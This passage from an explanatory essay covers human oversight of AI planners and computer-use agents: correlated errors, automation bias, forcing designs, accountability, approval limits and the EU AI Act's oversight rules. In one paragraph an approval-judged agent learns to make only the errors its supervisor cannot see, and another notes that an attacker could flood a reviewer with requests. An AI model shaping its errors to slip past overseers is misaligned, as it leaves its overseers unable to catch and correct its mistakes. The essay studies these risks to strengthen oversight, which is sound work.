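A higher correlation between the operator's and the planner's errors also makes the team look better, because the two disagree less often. With independent errors, they disagree on 26 routes in 100. At a correlation of 0.5, they disagree on 14 and work together more smoothly, but the operator's objections catch 2 real errors instead of 8.

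These numbers are illustrative. Even without a shared model, human and machine errors are seldom fully independent, because a blurred image or a false report can mislead both.

### When does sharing do more good than harm?

Sharing may also make the operator more accurate. Suppose it halves the operator's error rate to 10% but raises the correlation between the operator's errors and the planner's from 0 to 0.5. Both are then wrong on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 5.5%, of the routes, compared with 2% before, so the operator is a worse check on the planner despite being more accurate. The operator would be at least as good a check as before only if the correlation stayed below about 0.11.

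If sharing improves the planner enough, however, the correlation stops mattering, because the planner and operator can't both be wrong more often than the planner is. If the operator's information cuts the planner's error rate from 10% to 2%, shared errors cannot exceed 2%, even if the operator catches none of them. The objection is therefore strongest when information flows from the planner to the operator and doesn't reduce the planner's own errors.

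Lumbroso (2026) argues in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that an agent judged by approval learns what its supervisor will accept, which may differ from what the task requires. Suppose the planner makes 10 errors in 100 proposals and the operator catches 8. If the planner learns to avoid those 8, only the 2 the operator cannot see remain. The team is no worse off at that point, but the operator now catches nothing. The danger is that further learning will produce new errors of the kind the operator tends to miss.

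### Which parts are safer to share?

The main reply to the objection is that an operator can share the planner's goals and understand its role and limits without using the same evidence or reaching the same judgement. For example, pilots who share a checklist can still read separate instruments. The table lists the parts of a model roughly from safest to riskiest to share.

| Part of the model | Example | Likely effect of sharing it |
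|---|---|---|
| Roles and timing | The operator has 30 seconds to veto a strike | Prevents confusion without influencing the operator's view of the strike |
| Known limits | The planner takes no account of chat messages | Directs the operator's checks to likely errors |
| Goals | Protecting the convoy comes first | Helps the operator judge the plan by its purpose, unless both have the wrong goal |
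| Evidence | No missile battery covers the corridor | Fills gaps in knowledge but also spreads false reports |
| Conclusions | The direct route is best | Anchors the operator's judgement |

This order follows from the arguments and experiments above, but a direct comparison might change it. It also depends on the direction of sharing. Telling the planner about a missile battery corrects its data, but telling the operator that there is no battery may lead them to abandon a correct belief.

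Operators need some of the planner's evidence to supervise, so the form in which they receive it matters. Lumbroso describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, correct or not. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with language models in 2025. According to Lumbroso, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency.

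Lumbroso proposes that every important choice should come with the condition that would have changed it. In the four-aircraft mission, the planner might report that it chose the direct route because its map, last updated at 9:00, shows no battery covering the corridor, and that it would have chosen the detour if the map had shown one. An operator who read about a new battery at 9:40 could see at once that the choice was wrong, and one who missed the message would at least know what to look for. Lumbroso supports the proposal mainly with examples from his own work, which he says are not controlled evidence. The RoboLeader experiments also suggest caution, since participants who saw the age of a report accepted more wrong proposals than those who saw only the reason.

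### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

An operator who decides before seeing the planner's proposal cannot anchor on it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this order as one of three *cognitive forcing functions*, design features that push people to think when they decide.

The analysis covered 199 online workers. For each pictured meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements. Some designs showed its suggestion immediately. Of the three forcing designs, one made people decide first and then let them change their answer, one made them click a button to see the suggestion, and one made them wait 30 seconds for it. Another condition had no AI. The table shows how often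 people picked the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing design (p = 0.003). Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people still did far worse on these questions than they would have without the AI.

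Forcing also brought no significant gain across all questions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% with a forcing design. These rough estimates suggest that forcing helped people catch more bad advice but also led them to use less of the good advice.

These results pool all three forcing designs, so they don't isolate the effect of deciding first. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the designs. If the people who decided first were typical, about half of them started with the right ingredient on the questions the AI got wrong, but only about a quarter finished with it. Many would then have abandoned a sound judgement of their own. Buçinca and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they saw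 the machine's recommendation only after deciding for themselves.

The paper's abstract reports that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the evidence for this dislike is mixed. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but their lower average ratings for trust and preference could be due to chance. The clearest dislike came from people who enjoy mental effort. They trusted and liked the forcing designs less, although they benefited from them more than other people did.

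Deciding first would take more work for a supervisor of four aircraft than it took for these workers, because the supervisor would have to draw up a whole schedule. Before seeing the machine's proposal, the supervisor could instead state a few facts that any good plan must take into account, such as which targets headquarters has cancelled and which corridors are unsafe. Software could then check the proposal against them. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only on the small share of decisions where it is likely to help. That requires a way to predict which decisions those are. The machine's own uncertainty is one possible predictor, but a planner that lacks a fact may report low uncertainty about a wrong plan.

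### Accountability for accuracy

People may also think more independently if they expect to justify their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that participants showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Holding people accountable requires no change to the planner and takes no time during the decision.

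The effect of holding operators accountable will depend on what they have to answer for. If an employer investigates only the wrong plans that operators approve, they have a reason to reject good plans too. Measuring how quickly they clear the queue gives them a reason to approve everything. A fair assessment has to count both wrong approvals and wrong rejections, and consider what the operator could have known at the time. It is also uncertain how long the benefit of accountability would last in a job where months pass without a review.

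Reviewers also need a record of the operator's reasons. Lumbroso discusses a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges used their discretion in racially patterned ways when defendants had identical risk scores. Because the system did not require judges to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, the pattern became visible only in a later statistical study. Similarly, if a log showed only "approved", reviewers could not tell whether the operator had checked the chat window or clicked without reading. Asking for a written reason at every approval would take time, however, and operators might soon learn to paste the same sentence.

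### A second person

The pairs in Skitka's study made about as many errors as people working alone, which suggests that the two partners tended to miss the same events. If their misses had been independent, the pairs should have caught far more errors than one person would. For example, if two checkers each miss 40% of a machine's errors and their misses are independent, only 16% will get past both.

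This is understandable, because both partners watched the same screen and used the same aid, and each could assume the other was checking. A second person adds less protection when they share the first person's information, workload and expectations, and the same is true of an operator who shares the planner's.

The second person would probably be more useful with a separate source of evidence. In the four-aircraft mission, one operator could review the planner's proposals while the other, without seeing them, listed cancelled targets and new threats from the chat window. Software could flag any conflict between the list and the proposals. Skitka's experiment did not test this arrangement, which would need another trained operator for every shift and would still fail if the chat message was wrong.

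### Consent for irreversible actions

Management by consent is most valuable when nobody can undo the action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which concerns AI agents that operate a computer on a person's behalf, recommends that agents ask for confirmation before a step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside their usual scope, and that they choose reversible steps where possible, such as saving a draft before sending a message. These recommendations rest on a design argument, not an experiment with users.

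A reviewer can approve an action without judging it independently, and every extra request makes careful judgement less likely. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that sending too many actions for approval can reduce safety. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, of which 4 are harmful. If it asks for approval of all 200, a tired reviewer who catches 20% of the harmful ones will stop 0.8 on average. If it asks only about the 20 hardest to undo, and these include 3 harmful ones, a reviewer who catches 80% will stop 2.4 on average. Asking less often is safer here, even though one harmful action never reaches the reviewer. This depends on the agent recognising which actions are hard to undo, so the designer has to specify them correctly.

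### Four ways to oversee an agent

Most of these measures come from experiments in which a person judges one recommendation at a time. People who supervise AI agents can also intervene at different stages of the work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and identified four kinds of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works and reviewing the result. Planning with the agent is the most obvious opportunity to share a model. Controls set in advance can preserve a judgement the developer made before the agent proposed anything.

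*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four strategies with 48 people who supervised agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how people divided the work with the agent and how closely they were involved. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but not with equally strong gains in users' success at intervening once a problematic action was visible.

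A plan can therefore reduce harm without making the user a better supervisor. For example, if it cuts an agent's problematic actions from 20 to 10, and the user corrects 30% of them either way, the number left uncorrected falls from 14 to 7. With fewer problematic actions, researchers also have fewer chances to observe interventions, so any improvement in users' success is harder to detect.

Interviews and other qualitative findings suggested that the power to intervene was not enough unless users also recognised, while the agent was working, that a risky moment called for their judgement. No strategy scored best on all of the users' ratings. Chen and colleagues concluded that designers should help people recognise critical moments in time to act, and that maximising human involvement would not by itself achieve this.

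Making errors easier to find may not be enough either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a redesigned display of an agent's work. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14(4)(b), providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to the four-aircraft mission.

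Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it shortly before that date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

| High-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act | From 2 December 2027 |
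| Systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | Providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 |

The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses in Annex III. Other systems on the market before the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. The European Commission can also limit the oversight duties for some products where other safety laws give equivalent protection. Machinery is now covered separately, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules.

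A related duty on AI literacy already applies, but the amendment weakened it. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Awareness alone seems to prevent only some errors. Skitka's briefing reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and nearly all the pilots in the simulated engine fire shut down the engine despite being reminded how to confirm the alert. Operators can know that people over-rely on machines without realising when they are doing it themselves. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants' confidence stayed about the same from task to task, even though their success at finding defects varied greatly.

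Besides awareness, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. But Mitchell and colleagues, in their position paper on AI agents, object that such frameworks barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at each decision. A provider could test this by planting errors in a realistic trial and counting how many the overseers catch and how many correct outputs they reject.
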